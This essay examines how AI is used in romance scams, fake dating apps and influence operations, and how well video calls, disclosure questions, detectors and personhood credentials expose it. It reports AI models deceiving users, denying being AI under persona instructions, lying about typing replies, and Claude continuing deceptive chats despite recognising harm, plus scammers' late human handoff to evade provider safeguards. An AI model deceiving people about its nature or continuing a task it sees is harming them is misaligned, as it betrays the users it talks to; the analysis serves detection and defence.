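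SmarterArticles also reports Interpol's estimate that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. This too leaves open whether AI gives forced workers better tools or replaces them, since either could produce the gain.

The price of the model is probably no longer the main obstacle to automating text scams. Ransoms and existing compounds seem to better explain why so many people still type the messages.

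### "Date Bait" from advert to last payment

The Cambodian operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" automated part of the conversation. People typed requests into a group of ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and the operation's own software called the model through one API account. OpenAI could therefore see some of both the manual and the automated work.

The scam began with adverts for a high-end dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". Staff wrote the text with ChatGPT and aimed the adverts at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The chatbot receptionist asked each man who clicked to choose from a menu of women and types of relationship. A tracking link then took him to Telegram and came with a promotional code. Staff could presumably use both to see where he had come from.

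On Telegram, the receptionist appeared to continue the same conversation. Some replies were now automated and others came from people using ChatGPT, so it would be hard to identify the exact message at which a human took over. The conversation became more sexual, and the receptionist invited him to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or another called "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes.

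The "mentor", the closer, then set him tasks that required increasingly large payments, such as buying a VIP card, backing a "chosen girl" in a competition or putting down a hotel deposit. The last payment was an invented fee, such as a "verification deposit", which the staff called the "kill". Once he had paid as much as he could, the staff blocked him on Telegram and marked his case closed.

The "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team" departments match the contact and trust-building stages well. The mentors may have belonged to a third department, the "Supervisor Team", although OpenAI does not say so.

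OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. That estimate, and those of the group's daily takings and number of open conversations, are based on what the scammers typed into the model. Workers who report to a demanding supervisor have a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI had no bank records to check their figures against. Even the size of a single demand is uncertain. In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data error. That was roughly $1,200 at the exchange rate of early 2026, but OpenAI's caption gives $12,000.

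If the group really took thousands of dollars a day from hundreds of victims a month, the average victim lost anywhere from under $100 to a little over $1,000. Long romance-baiting scams can take six-figure sums from one person. The smaller sums may help explain why the group used a chatbot, because a few hundred dollars does not justify weeks of even a badly paid worker's time.

### Fewer workers or more from each

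People who study these scams disagree about where they are heading. Eric Huber, who leads a TD Bank team that investigates criminal groups, presented research on the compounds' software at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it, according to *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026), a report from the event. Huber showed translation software, a reply generator that takes in a victim's profile and the worker's false persona, and a customer management system that tracks each victim's stage in the fraud and sets daily contact targets. Managers punish workers who miss these targets.

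That fits the workers' accounts. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, also described criminals there using AI to commit large-scale fraud.

Ling Li, who has written a book on the compounds, told Ang (2025) in *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes* that AI already writes and sends the first messages in some centers and may eventually take over the later steps. Li is also one of Gressel's co-authors, so her forecast and the paper's are not independent. In the same article, Interpol analyst Stephanie Baroud doubted that AI would end the trafficking and expected criminal networks to find other uses for their smuggling routes.

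Some of this disagreement is about timing. Huber described tools in use in 2026, while Li was talking about what may come. Jetton had seen no fall in trafficking by February 2026 but expected the number of "worker bees" to shrink over time. A tool that lets one person handle 100 chats already replaces labour in a sense, because those chats would once have needed more people. Whether anyone leaves the compound depends on whether managers use the extra capacity to cut staff or to reach more targets, and Koorimannil's 50,000 targets suggest the latter.

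The number of scam compounds is not a reliable measure of how many people work in them. Amnesty International identified 86 compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, despite a government crackdown, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). But the industry was also splintering into smaller operations, some of them in residential areas. If a large compound splits into five small ones, the count rises by four without any new workers, so the number of sites could rise while the workforce fell.

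AI has also created at least one new job. Compounds now advertise for "AI models", people who appear on live video calls with their faces altered by software. Adverts described about 100 calls a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026). *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reported that in late October 2026 a recruiter offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for what looked like this kind of video work in Pakistan. That is nearly three times the country's income per person. An operator offering that much evidently still values having a live person on the call.

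The evidence that these scams still rely on human labour is biased, because nearly all of it comes from workers who escaped, files they smuggled out, or software sold to compounds. A scam run by software from a rented flat would have no trafficked workers to interview and no large building to photograph. Erin West, a former California prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that the compounds have been investigators' "big window" into the industry. If some groups have already automated most of the work, investigators using these sources would be slow to find them.

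On present evidence, AI is mainly raising scam workers' output rather than replacing them, though it has come closest to replacing them at first contact. A new staffing map like the one from Myanmar would be a better test of replacement than another count of buildings. Replacement would be evident if, for example, a division that once needed 260 people for chat now needed 60 and took in as much money.

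### Why a person may keep the last step

Insiders said that compounds leave extracting money to senior staff because a clumsy demand can waste weeks of work. The closer has to improvise when a target hesitates and notice when a target is becoming suspicious. Automating the job would also save little. Senior and technical staff combined made up only 13% of the workforce in the Myanmar division, so a manager who replaced the closers would risk most of the income to save a few salaries.

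Model providers' safeguards may also encourage scammers to hand the target to a person late in the scam. Friendly chat looks harmless, and three standard content filters detected none of the simulated romance chats in the same study. A request to invest is easier to recognise. Mirsky told Greenberg that handing the target to a person at the end would get around the provider's safeguards altogether. Anthropic replied that the study had used an old model, and that its newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers suspect that this figure covers conversations that include the appeal for money. If they are right, better safeguards could make the late handoff more common, because the friendly chat would still get through.

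"Date Bait" complicates this argument. Its mentors had ChatGPT write the messages that pressed men to pay, so a person held the closer's job while a model supplied much of the wording. OpenAI eventually banned the accounts, but ChatGPT had already written those messages. Human control of the last step can therefore range from a skilled manipulator writing each message to a worker who pastes in text and decides when to stop.

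Several changes could remove even that worker. A model might become as good at closing as a senior specialist, though for ethical reasons nobody has tested this with real money. Scammers might also make wider use of models they run on their own machines, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to make forced labour less viable, which would raise labour costs while software gets cheaper.

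Insiders say they guard the final step because a mistake there throws away weeks of human effort. That argument would weaken if software could do those weeks of chatting for a few dollars. Scammers would lose much less from a failed demand, so they could risk letting software make it. They would still lose whatever the target might have paid, so the change would probably come first in scams like "Date Bait", where each victim brings in little money and the demands follow a set sequence. They would be slowest to use software on a target with a large pension.

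Even then, Jetton expects scam operations to still need recruiters, some engineers to set things up, people to handle the money, and others to coordinate the "mules" through whose accounts it passes.

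## Why proof that a person is present does not settle the matter

Scam compounds hire people for live video even as they use software for more of the typing. A network of dating apps that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 used both. An app studio in China used Anthropic's Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play characters on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages.

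The studio also recruited real people, gig workers who joined by invitation, and mixed their profiles into the same feed as the AI personas, at about one worker to three personas. The studio sought users in the United States, who could not tell the workers from the personas. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users paid for more with in-app coins.

Claude kept up its conversations without human help, moving each user through a fixed series of stages. Its instructions were never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The workers did what Claude could not, mainly appearing on live video and following users back on social media. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. When the workers sent messages, a small model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Like the mentors in "Date Bait", they sent a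 model's words from a human's account. The tap also prevented any automatic reply from Claude, which suggests that Claude could write from the workers' profiles as well.

Within any single chat, this looked like an ordinary role-play or companion app. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A single profile's message rate would not have revealed the software either. Spread evenly, 2.36 million messages come to about 36 a day for each persona, which an active human dater could match.

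The harm is harder to measure than the deception. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) points out in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* that Anthropic did not publish the users' ages or how much money they lost.

### What a live call shows

A call with one of these workers showed the user a real person who could wave or answer a question on the spot. But the user could not learn from the call who had written the previous night's messages, or that the studio was paying the person to talk to him. Ruth's adviser, in the invented case at the start, wanted her savings, yet he would have passed the same check without any AI because he was a real man.

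The calls also made the other profiles more believable. According to Anthropic, the workers were there to convince users that the app was authentic, and a user who had spoken to one real match would doubt the others less. But one successful call can be poor evidence that the other profiles are real. Suppose one match in five on an honest app agrees to a video call. Only a quarter of the profiles on the studio's apps had a worker behind them, but workers earned money from calls, so suppose nearly all of them agreed. Calls would then succeed slightly more often on the fraudulent app than on the honest one. These acceptance rates are invented, and Anthropic does not report how often workers took calls, but any operation that pays people to be available will have a similar advantage over honest strangers.

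A persona that keeps making excuses to avoid a call gives the user some information, although shy or cautious people make excuses too. The call also has to be interactive to show that a person is present, because the studio's system used pre-recorded "video" when no worker was free. On face-swapped calls from scam compounds, someone is present, but it isn't the person in the photographs.

Some dating companies now run a live check themselves. Tinder made a video selfie compulsory in 2025 to reduce bots and romance scams, according to Global Dating Insights' *Tinder and Zoom to Integrate World ID Eye-Scanning*. The selfie shows that a live person was in front of the camera when the account was checked, but not who types from the account afterwards. Most people give up a minute and some privacy to take it. A call with a stranger is a greater burden, particularly for someone hiding from a former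 partner or someone who finds speech difficult.

### Asking "are you an AI?"

Asking outright whether a chat partner is an AI takes little effort, and an admission is good evidence, since a person has little reason to claim to be software. A denial is much weaker evidence. Gressel and colleagues tested three models in use in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, after telling them to keep up a human persona. They asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each and got no admissions in 300 attempts. In their week-long trial, one participant became suspicious and asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer. The partner claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

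Later tests on other models gave similar results. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, ran six text models through 7,000 test cases each. As plain assistants, most of the models almost always admitted to being AI. Giving them a simple human character cut the rate to under half for most of them, and explicitly ordering them to conceal that they were AI cut it below 1.5% for all six. When the researchers added a standing instruction to disclose alongside the order to conceal, the rate still stayed under 25%.

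*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 17 text models. Without instructions to hide that they were AI, the models disclosed it between 8% and 92% of the time when asked directly. The researchers then gave the best performers, including some speech models, a one-sentence instruction to conceal it, and their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%.

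At those rates, a denial is weak evidence that a profile on the dating apps belongs to a real person. Three profiles in four were AI, so a user who picked one at random had a 75% chance of talking to software. Suppose he asks whether it is AI, and that real people always say no. If the AI personas admitted it 27% of the time, a denial would lower that chance only to about 69%. If they admitted it 1.5% of the time, the chance would stay at almost 75%.

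Most people do not ask directly whether they are dealing with a person. *RealityTest* asked 784 people in 49 countries to write or speak what they would say next to find out, and only 31% of their responses were direct questions. In dating scenarios, fewer people asked directly and more requested something like a video call, probably because the question could offend a real match. Daters therefore tend to choose the check that the studio's workers were there to pass. The studio's software also recorded which users had begun to suspect a bot, so asking could alert the operator.

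Asking "Are you human?" also works badly when AI and people produce replies together, because a worker who taps a suggested reply can truthfully say yes. "Did you write this yourself?" would be more relevant, but when the trial participant asked nearly that, the answer was a lie.

Disclosure on request is more useful against careless companies than against fraudsters. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models mentioned being AI in over 99% of responses under neutral instructions but in only 36% when they played professionals such as a financial adviser, though nobody had told them to hide it. The questions were about their knowledge and expertise, so these were mostly omissions rather than answers to "are you an AI?" In a follow-up, adding an instruction to answer honestly about their nature raised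 disclosure from 23% to 67%. An honest company can easily add that instruction.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to go further and build disclosure into the model, so that customers cannot switch it off. The model would disclose that it is an AI only when asked directly, which lets people continue role-play undisturbed, but they accept that this cannot help someone who doesn't think to ask. If this worked, a denial from a model that a company hosts would become real evidence. The user would still have to know which model he was talking to, and a fraudster could retrain an open-weight model. Laws that require disclosure are similarly weak against people already committing fraud.

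### Challenge questions

Gressel and colleagues suggest giving the other party a task that people do better than language models, such as certain kinds of counting or spatial perception, because a strange failure could expose a chatbot. But any list of such tasks goes out of date as models improve, and a person who struggles with numbers or has poor eyesight could fail too.

People also do badly when they invent their own tests. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reuses 557 pairs of chats from an experiment in which questioners talked to a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then guessed which was the person. They were right 55% of the time, but only 40% of the time, worse than chance, when the AI played an introverted, nerdy student. The questioners knew that one of the two was a machine and could ask whatever they liked. Someone chatting with a new dating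 match has no such warning, although they may have weeks instead of five minutes.

A correct answer to a puzzle shows only that a competent person or AI handled that one message, since a pipeline that can bring in a worker for a video call can also bring one in to solve a puzzle.

Asking the person on a call what the two of you discussed last Tuesday is an imperfect test of continuity. Failure to answer is a useful warning, though honest people also forget. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because the worker may have the chat open on another screen or have read a colleague's notes, as agents in the Scam Empire leak did.

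### Detecting text that people and AI wrote together

A live call does not establish who wrote the messages, a question that detectors of AI-written text address. The best commercial tools are good at recognising text written entirely by a model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested two of them on reviews of scientific papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the human-written reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%.

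AI detectors made more errors on reviews that people wrote and AI then polished. Pangram labelled 3.1% of them "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, although both tools also offer a "mixed" label. Error rates were similar for reviews that people had translated with a language model.

A platform could treat the "mixed" label as suspicious too, but it would then flag more innocent people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both tools on essays written before ChatGPT existed, so essentially every "AI" or "mixed" label was a mistake. The false positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, was very low for the "AI" label, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results.

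Part of the difficulty is that AI editing affects style differently from AI generation, not just less strongly. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that fully generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and a more even spread of word frequencies. AI editing barely increased the variety and made the spread slightly less even. A classifier using 14 measures of style could separate edited from generated text almost perfectly, but was much worse at separating edited from human text. Given one edited and one human text, it ranked the edited text as more AI-like about 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

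EditLens, a detector designed for edited text, did better in the same study, catching 91% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 5%. Those texts were long English passages such as encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, so the result may not carry over to chat.

Newer tools try to measure how much AI contributed to a text instead of giving it a single label. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren et al., 2026) estimates whether AI edited each word and how heavily. The overall amount of editing is S = Q × M, where Q is the share of words that AI affected and M is the average size of those changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Light corrections to 80% of the words (M = 0.25) and a complete rewrite of 20% (M = 1) both give S = 0.2, but the word-level scores distinguish the two cases. Given one edited word and one untouched word, the tool scores the edited word higher about 88% of the time.

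A scale is more informative than a single verdict, but it handles translation badly. If software translates a person's writing into English, a high score for AI involvement would be accurate about the wording, since the software supplied every English word, but it would mislead readers about who the author is, because all of the meaning came from the person.

AI text is harder to detect in chat than in essays because the messages are short and the authorship can change from one to the next. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test on texts written jointly by people and AI, in which detectors did poorly when segments were short, authorship alternated often or people had edited the AI's sentences. In Hager and colleagues' chats, where one side was either wholly human or wholly AI, GPTZero correctly identified the human in a pair 89% of the time. Its accuracy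 fell to 77% when it classified a single conversation, which is what a dating-app user would need.

Some people might ask a chatbot for its opinion instead. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 96% of pairs correctly when the AI had no persona but only 59% when it had one, and scammers nearly always use a persona. A chatbot may well be better at judging whether a conversation resembles a scam, which is usually the more important question.

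### What detection costs people who write with help

Even a perfect detector of AI wording would mostly flag honest people. A dating service with 10,000 accounts might have 100 scammers who edit everything with AI, 1,000 honest people who write through a translation tool, and 8,900 honest people who write unaided. A detector that caught 91% of the AI-assisted accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 91 scammers, 910 translation-tool users and 445 unaided writers. Only about 6% of the flagged accounts would belong to scammers. A perfect detector would raise that to only about 9%, because it would flag all 100 scammers and all 1,000 translation-tool users. This mix of users is invented, but the problem remains wherever honest people who use AI far outnumber dishonest ones.

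Detectors can also wrongly flag people who write unaided in a second language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English writers had submitted to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A low rate is not enough to recommend a detector, because one that never flagged anything would also score 0%.

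The researchers then tested the same manuscripts after professional human editors had improved the English. One detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. The author and the content had not changed, so these tools were responding partly to style.

Short messages may make this worse. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection company, that its errors differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Nearly every chat message is shorter than that. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI.

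On the studio's apps, a good detector could have correctly flagged a worker's messages as written by a model, and a live call could have correctly confirmed that she was a real person. A Portuguese speaker who uses a translation app to flirt in English could get the same two results. The difference is that a company was paying the worker for each message and charging the man who received it, and neither check covers payments.

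### Credentials that prove someone is one person

Proof-of-personhood systems aim to guarantee one account per person. The best known is World, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which scans people's irises with a device called an Orb. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* reports that Tinder began offering a World badge globally in April 2026 after a pilot in Japan. Someone who has visited an Orb can link their World ID to a Tinder profile, which gives Tinder proof that a unique person is behind the account, but not the iris scan or the person's identity. In InsideHook's *Does the Future of Dating Apps Involve Retinal Scans?*, Yoel Roth of Match Group, Tinder's parent company, calls this a way to "help know the person on the other end is real".

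This kind of credential would do more than the other checks to limit scale. If an independent service required one for every profile, the studio would have needed more than 4,700 extra people to obtain credentials for its AI personas. Finding and paying them would have removed much of the advantage of using software.

The gig workers, however, would have passed a check for personhood. They were real and presumably unique, and a credential at sign-up would not have stopped a model from writing their replies. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which discusses trust in AI agents, notes that an agent's uniqueness depends on its model, operator and declared abilities rather than on a body. When someone hands a verified account to an agent, the person's badge gives no information about the agent. The check can also miss forced labour, since a compound that holds hundreds of trafficked workers could make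 each of them enrol.

The studio also owned the apps, already advertised every user as human, and could have shown a verification badge beside any profile. A badge protects users only if they can confirm it with someone other than the company that displays it.

Honest users have to travel to an Orb and have their irises scanned to get the badge. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. As long as the badge is optional and uncommon, a Tinder user can infer almost nothing from a match not having one. Making it compulsory would change that, but would shut out people who live far from an Orb or do not want to give a company their biometric data.

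The privacy protections also limit how much a badge helps after a fraud. They let honest daters avoid revealing their names to every match, but someone who has lost money to a badge-holder learns only that the account belonged to one real person. The victim gets no name and no record of who wrote the messages or paid for them.

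## Cyborg accounts: detecting a mixture of human and automated posting

A badge does not show who writes an account's posts, but the posts may contain clues. Researchers who study public social media use the term "cyborg account" for an account run partly by a person and partly by software. They were studying these accounts on Twitter long before software could hold a convincing conversation.

### Regular and irregular posting

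*Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) expands a 2010 conference paper. The researchers collected 512,407 Twitter accounts over a month and sorted them into humans, bots and cyborgs. The typical cyborg was a harmless account whose owner tweeted now and then while a program posted headlines from a favourite news site. Many others belonged to companies, where an automated feed posted the news and employees answered customers.

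To build a test set, the researchers labelled 2,000 human, 2,000 bot and 2,000 cyborg accounts by hand, usually after reading 60 or more tweets from each. They took original and specific remarks as signs of a human, and duplicate tweets and spam links as signs of a bot. They labelled an account a cyborg if it showed clear evidence of both. They excluded accounts they found too hard to label, so the test was easier than real use would be.

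The classifier has four parts. The first measures how regular the gaps between tweets are, and the second compares the text with known spam. The third looks at account details, such as how often the tweets contain links and whether they came from a phone, the Twitter website or an automated tool. The fourth is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the final label.

The timing measure is the entropy of the gaps between posts, which is higher when the gaps are harder to predict. The calculation sorts the gaps into bins by length. If a share pᵢ of the gaps falls into bin i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. In an invented example, three accounts have eight gaps each. A bot that posts every hour has all its gaps in one bin, so its entropy is 0. A person whose gaps spread evenly over four bins, from minutes to days, has an entropy of 2. A cyborg has six hourly gaps from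 a news feed and two gaps in separate bins from when its owner stepped in, so its entropy is about 1.06.

This simple version ignores the order of the gaps. A bot that alternates between ten-minute and two-hour gaps would score 1 bit, although its schedule is fixed. Chu and colleagues therefore measured how unpredictable each gap is once the earlier gaps are known, which gives 0 for this bot. In a short record, nearly every long run of gaps occurs only once, which makes any account look predictable, so they added a correction that grows with the share of unique runs. They also left out the timing measure for accounts with 100 or fewer tweets.

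Timing alone classified 82.8% of the accounts correctly, and the full system reached 96.0%. The system almost never confused a human with a bot. It was least accurate on cyborgs, misclassifying 5.1% of them as bots and 3.3% as humans. The cyborgs misclassified as human often had owners who replied to followers by hand, which made the timing of their posts less regular. A fraud pipeline in which a person writes the important replies would be harder to detect for the same reason.

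The classifier labelled 53.2% of all the accounts in the study human, 36.2% cyborg and 10.5% bot. Because the cyborg class was so large and included many businesses and blogs, the label was not evidence of deception. The classifier also relied on habits that a scam persona doesn't need. Bots in the study put links in 97% of their tweets, compared with 29% for humans, but a fake romantic partner can chat for weeks without sending one.

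### An account whose label keeps changing

Chu and colleagues gave each account one label for its whole history. *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2024) instead defines a cyborg as an account that a bot detector classifies as a bot in one period and a human in another, with a large difference between the detector's scores.

They used an existing detector called BotHunter, which gives a score from 0 (almost certainly human) to 1 (almost certainly a bot), and ran it separately on each day's tweets. A score of 0.70 or more counted as a bot. Write sₜ for the score on day t, and let bₜ be 1 if the label that day is "bot" and 0 if it is "human". The method then needs two numbers:

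- F = Σ |bₜ − bₜ₋₁|, the number of times the label flips.
- D = the average of |sₜ − sₜ₋₁| over the days on which it flips.

An account is a cyborg if F is at least 3 and D is at least 0.10. (In some places the paper requires more than three flips, and it counts them sometimes over a month and sometimes over the whole collection.)

Suppose an account scores 0.62, 0.81, 0.55, 0.77 and 0.58 on five days. Its label goes from human to bot and back twice, so F = 4. The scores change by 0.19, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.19, so D is about 0.22 and the account counts as a cyborg. Another account scores 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.68. Its label also flips four times, but D is only 0.03. The second rule excludes this account because its scores stay close to the cut-off.

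Ng and colleagues applied the method to English tweets about the coronavirus pandemic and the 2020 US election. They kept only accounts that were active in every month of the data, just under 3.2 million in total. Cyborgs made up about 16% of the accounts in the coronavirus data and 21% in the election data.

These accounts were on both sides of the arguments about vaccines and the election, and they discussed much the same topics as other accounts. They had slightly more followers and followed about twice as many accounts. They were also more likely to be on the shortest path between other users, a position that helps an account pass information from one group to another. But they scored lower on a measure of connection to other influential accounts.

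The researchers then classified a sample of about 4,500 cyborgs by hand. Activists made up 36%, well-known people such as politicians and celebrities 27%, and other kinds of account 12%. Twitter had suspended the remaining 25%. Elsewhere the researchers put the suspension rate at around half, and they do not explain the difference. In the coronavirus data, cyborg accounts that were still online averaged about ten years old, compared with about eight for both humans and bots. Ng and colleagues suggest that cyborgs either evade bot detectors or benefit from tolerant platforms. A simpler explanation may be that politicians and committed activists have reasons to keep one account for a long time.

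### A changing operator or an unreliable score

A label can flip because a person took over from a program or because the detector is unreliable. Each daily score is based on one day's tweets, and many people post only a handful a day. An account that one person always runs might have a true score of exactly 0.70, with daily scores that vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the label will flip on about half of all days, and the score will change by about 0.16 on average at each flip. The account would pass both tests for a cyborg even though nothing about it has changed.

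Published work on a similar tool suggests that this risk is real. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months from Botometer, then the most widely used detector in social science. They chose clear cases, such as members of the US Congress and openly labelled bots, but the scores still varied enough over time to move accounts across the usual cut-offs. Accuracy also depended on language. When comparing a bot with a politician, Botometer scored the bot higher 93% of the time for American politicians, but only 76% of the time for German politicians and German-language bots.

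In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots, meaning automated accounts that malicious actors use to manipulate opinion. They found no social bots among them.

BotHunter is a different program from Botometer, so these results may not apply to it, although the two share some training data. Ng and colleagues also anticipated the objection, answering that they ignored accounts that flipped only once or twice, that few accounts flip often, and that errors should balance out in such a large dataset. The last point is wrong if the detector makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on a percentage, but a detector that wrongly flags one human in ten will still do so among three million accounts.

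In the coronavirus data, cyborgs flipped from bot to human about as often as from human to bot, roughly 3.6 times each way. For any account, the two counts can differ by at most one, because each flip reverses the one before it.

In both of the paper's datasets, the share of cyborgs is almost exactly the share of accounts with more than three flips. The requirement for a large change in score, which is meant to protect against noise, therefore seems to have excluded hardly anyone, or else the researchers did not apply it in their count.

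Their best reply is that two of the authors manually checked a sample and agreed that the accounts were cyborgs. But the high agreement score they report, 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, measures agreement on whether an account belonged to an activist, a well-known person or someone else, not on whether it was partly automated. They also do not report mixing in ordinary accounts to see whether the checkers could tell the difference. They accept that some "bot-like" periods may have been a social media manager retweeting by hand, which would be a real change of operator but not automation.

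The method probably finds accounts that behave inconsistently, and some of these must be real mixtures, but it is unclear how many. A better test would run the method on accounts whose operators are already known. If openly labelled bots and people who write all their own posts rarely flipped, this objection would mostly disappear.

Another approach is to look for sudden changes in an account's writing instead of calculating a bot score. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, a tool that searches an account's history for abrupt shifts in sentence structure or predictability, which could mean the owner has sold or automated the account. A new employee or a change of subject could also cause such a shift, and the tool would miss an operator who has AI polish every message from the first day, because there would be no shift to find.

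### From single accounts to coordination

Even a perfect account detector would miss a campaign in which every account belongs to a real person who posts by hand. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this "cyborg propaganda". A central hub chooses the message, AI rewrites it in each supporter's style, and the supporters post it themselves. The paper cites reporting that a platform called LogiVote offers AI-written comments for supporters to post, and has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Under Ng's method, these accounts would show normal human behaviour, because the automation happens before the text reaches them.

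Comparing accounts avoids the need to decide whether a person or a program wrote each post. Forty accounts posting the same slogan in the same minute would need some explanation, even if each post looked ordinary by itself. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, citing a survey of the field, describe a shift from classifiers that judge single accounts to methods that look for groups.

Coordination is often innocent, though. Fan groups, trade unions and charities ask their supporters to post at the same time. In 2018 Meta therefore treated coordination as an offence only when groups "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Kunst and colleagues argue that Meta has since narrowed its focus to hostile actors, which leaves out supporters who post under their own names while hiding who wrote their posts.

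AI removes the easiest sign of coordination to spot, identical text, because it can word every post differently. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that studies of whole campaigns are often retrospective and hard to use in real time, and that they may fail against new tactics.

A case from Anthropic shows the kind of evidence such an investigation can use. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had invented journalists and a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, with the tone adjusted for each region.

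Honest local newspapers can show a similar pattern when they all carry the same wire story, so the three-minute cluster was suggestive but not enough on its own. Anthropic also knew that one customer had generated the articles, that the sites shared a hosting setup, and that the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks. Its investigators found the customer's account through a wider inquiry into influence operations in the region, so the cluster may not have been the first lead. The network had little observable engagement from real readers.

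A model provider can sometimes link accounts that look unrelated on a social network. In a case connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, OpenAI found from its records that a user had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts, one with more than 600,000 followers and another with 827. None of the accounts declared a connection to Rybar, and on X the tweets would have looked like different remarks from six unrelated people.

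OpenAI's largest case relied much more on people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, equivalent teams in others, thousands of accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams apparently used AI for tasks such as translation, monitoring and writing posts, but mostly ran the models on their own machines. A test for automated accounts would be poorly suited to an operation with hundreds of staff who can post by hand.

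These numbers are only the user's claims, but OpenAI's investigators matched some of the user's other claims to public posts. One report mentioned an unusual Japanese hashtag from a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. A small number of posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot used the hashtag, and the accounts' creation dates clustered in late October 2025. On Bluesky, five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo were all created on the same day.

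Some of the claimed tactics would leave few public traces. The user said operators provoked Hui into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. An outside researcher could see the arguments, but only X could check whether the complaints came from a connected group. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed them.

The operation's reach seems to have been small for its size. By the user's count, one unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. But engagement figures are a poor measure of the harm to people the operators harassed directly.

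### When a person approves or steers the AI

People can also have a much smaller role than these operators did. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. A researcher reviewed each comment before posting it. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it.

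The reviewer decided to post the comments but did not write them, like the dating-app workers who tapped a suggested reply. The review did not make the comments honest, since some of the accounts claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor. Knowing that a human checked a comment is therefore not enough to establish what they were checking for.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, the problem is reversed. The accounts are supposed to be software, and researchers want to know which ones people are secretly steering. Posts in which agents claimed to be conscious or founded a religion attracted worldwide attention. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of this activity.

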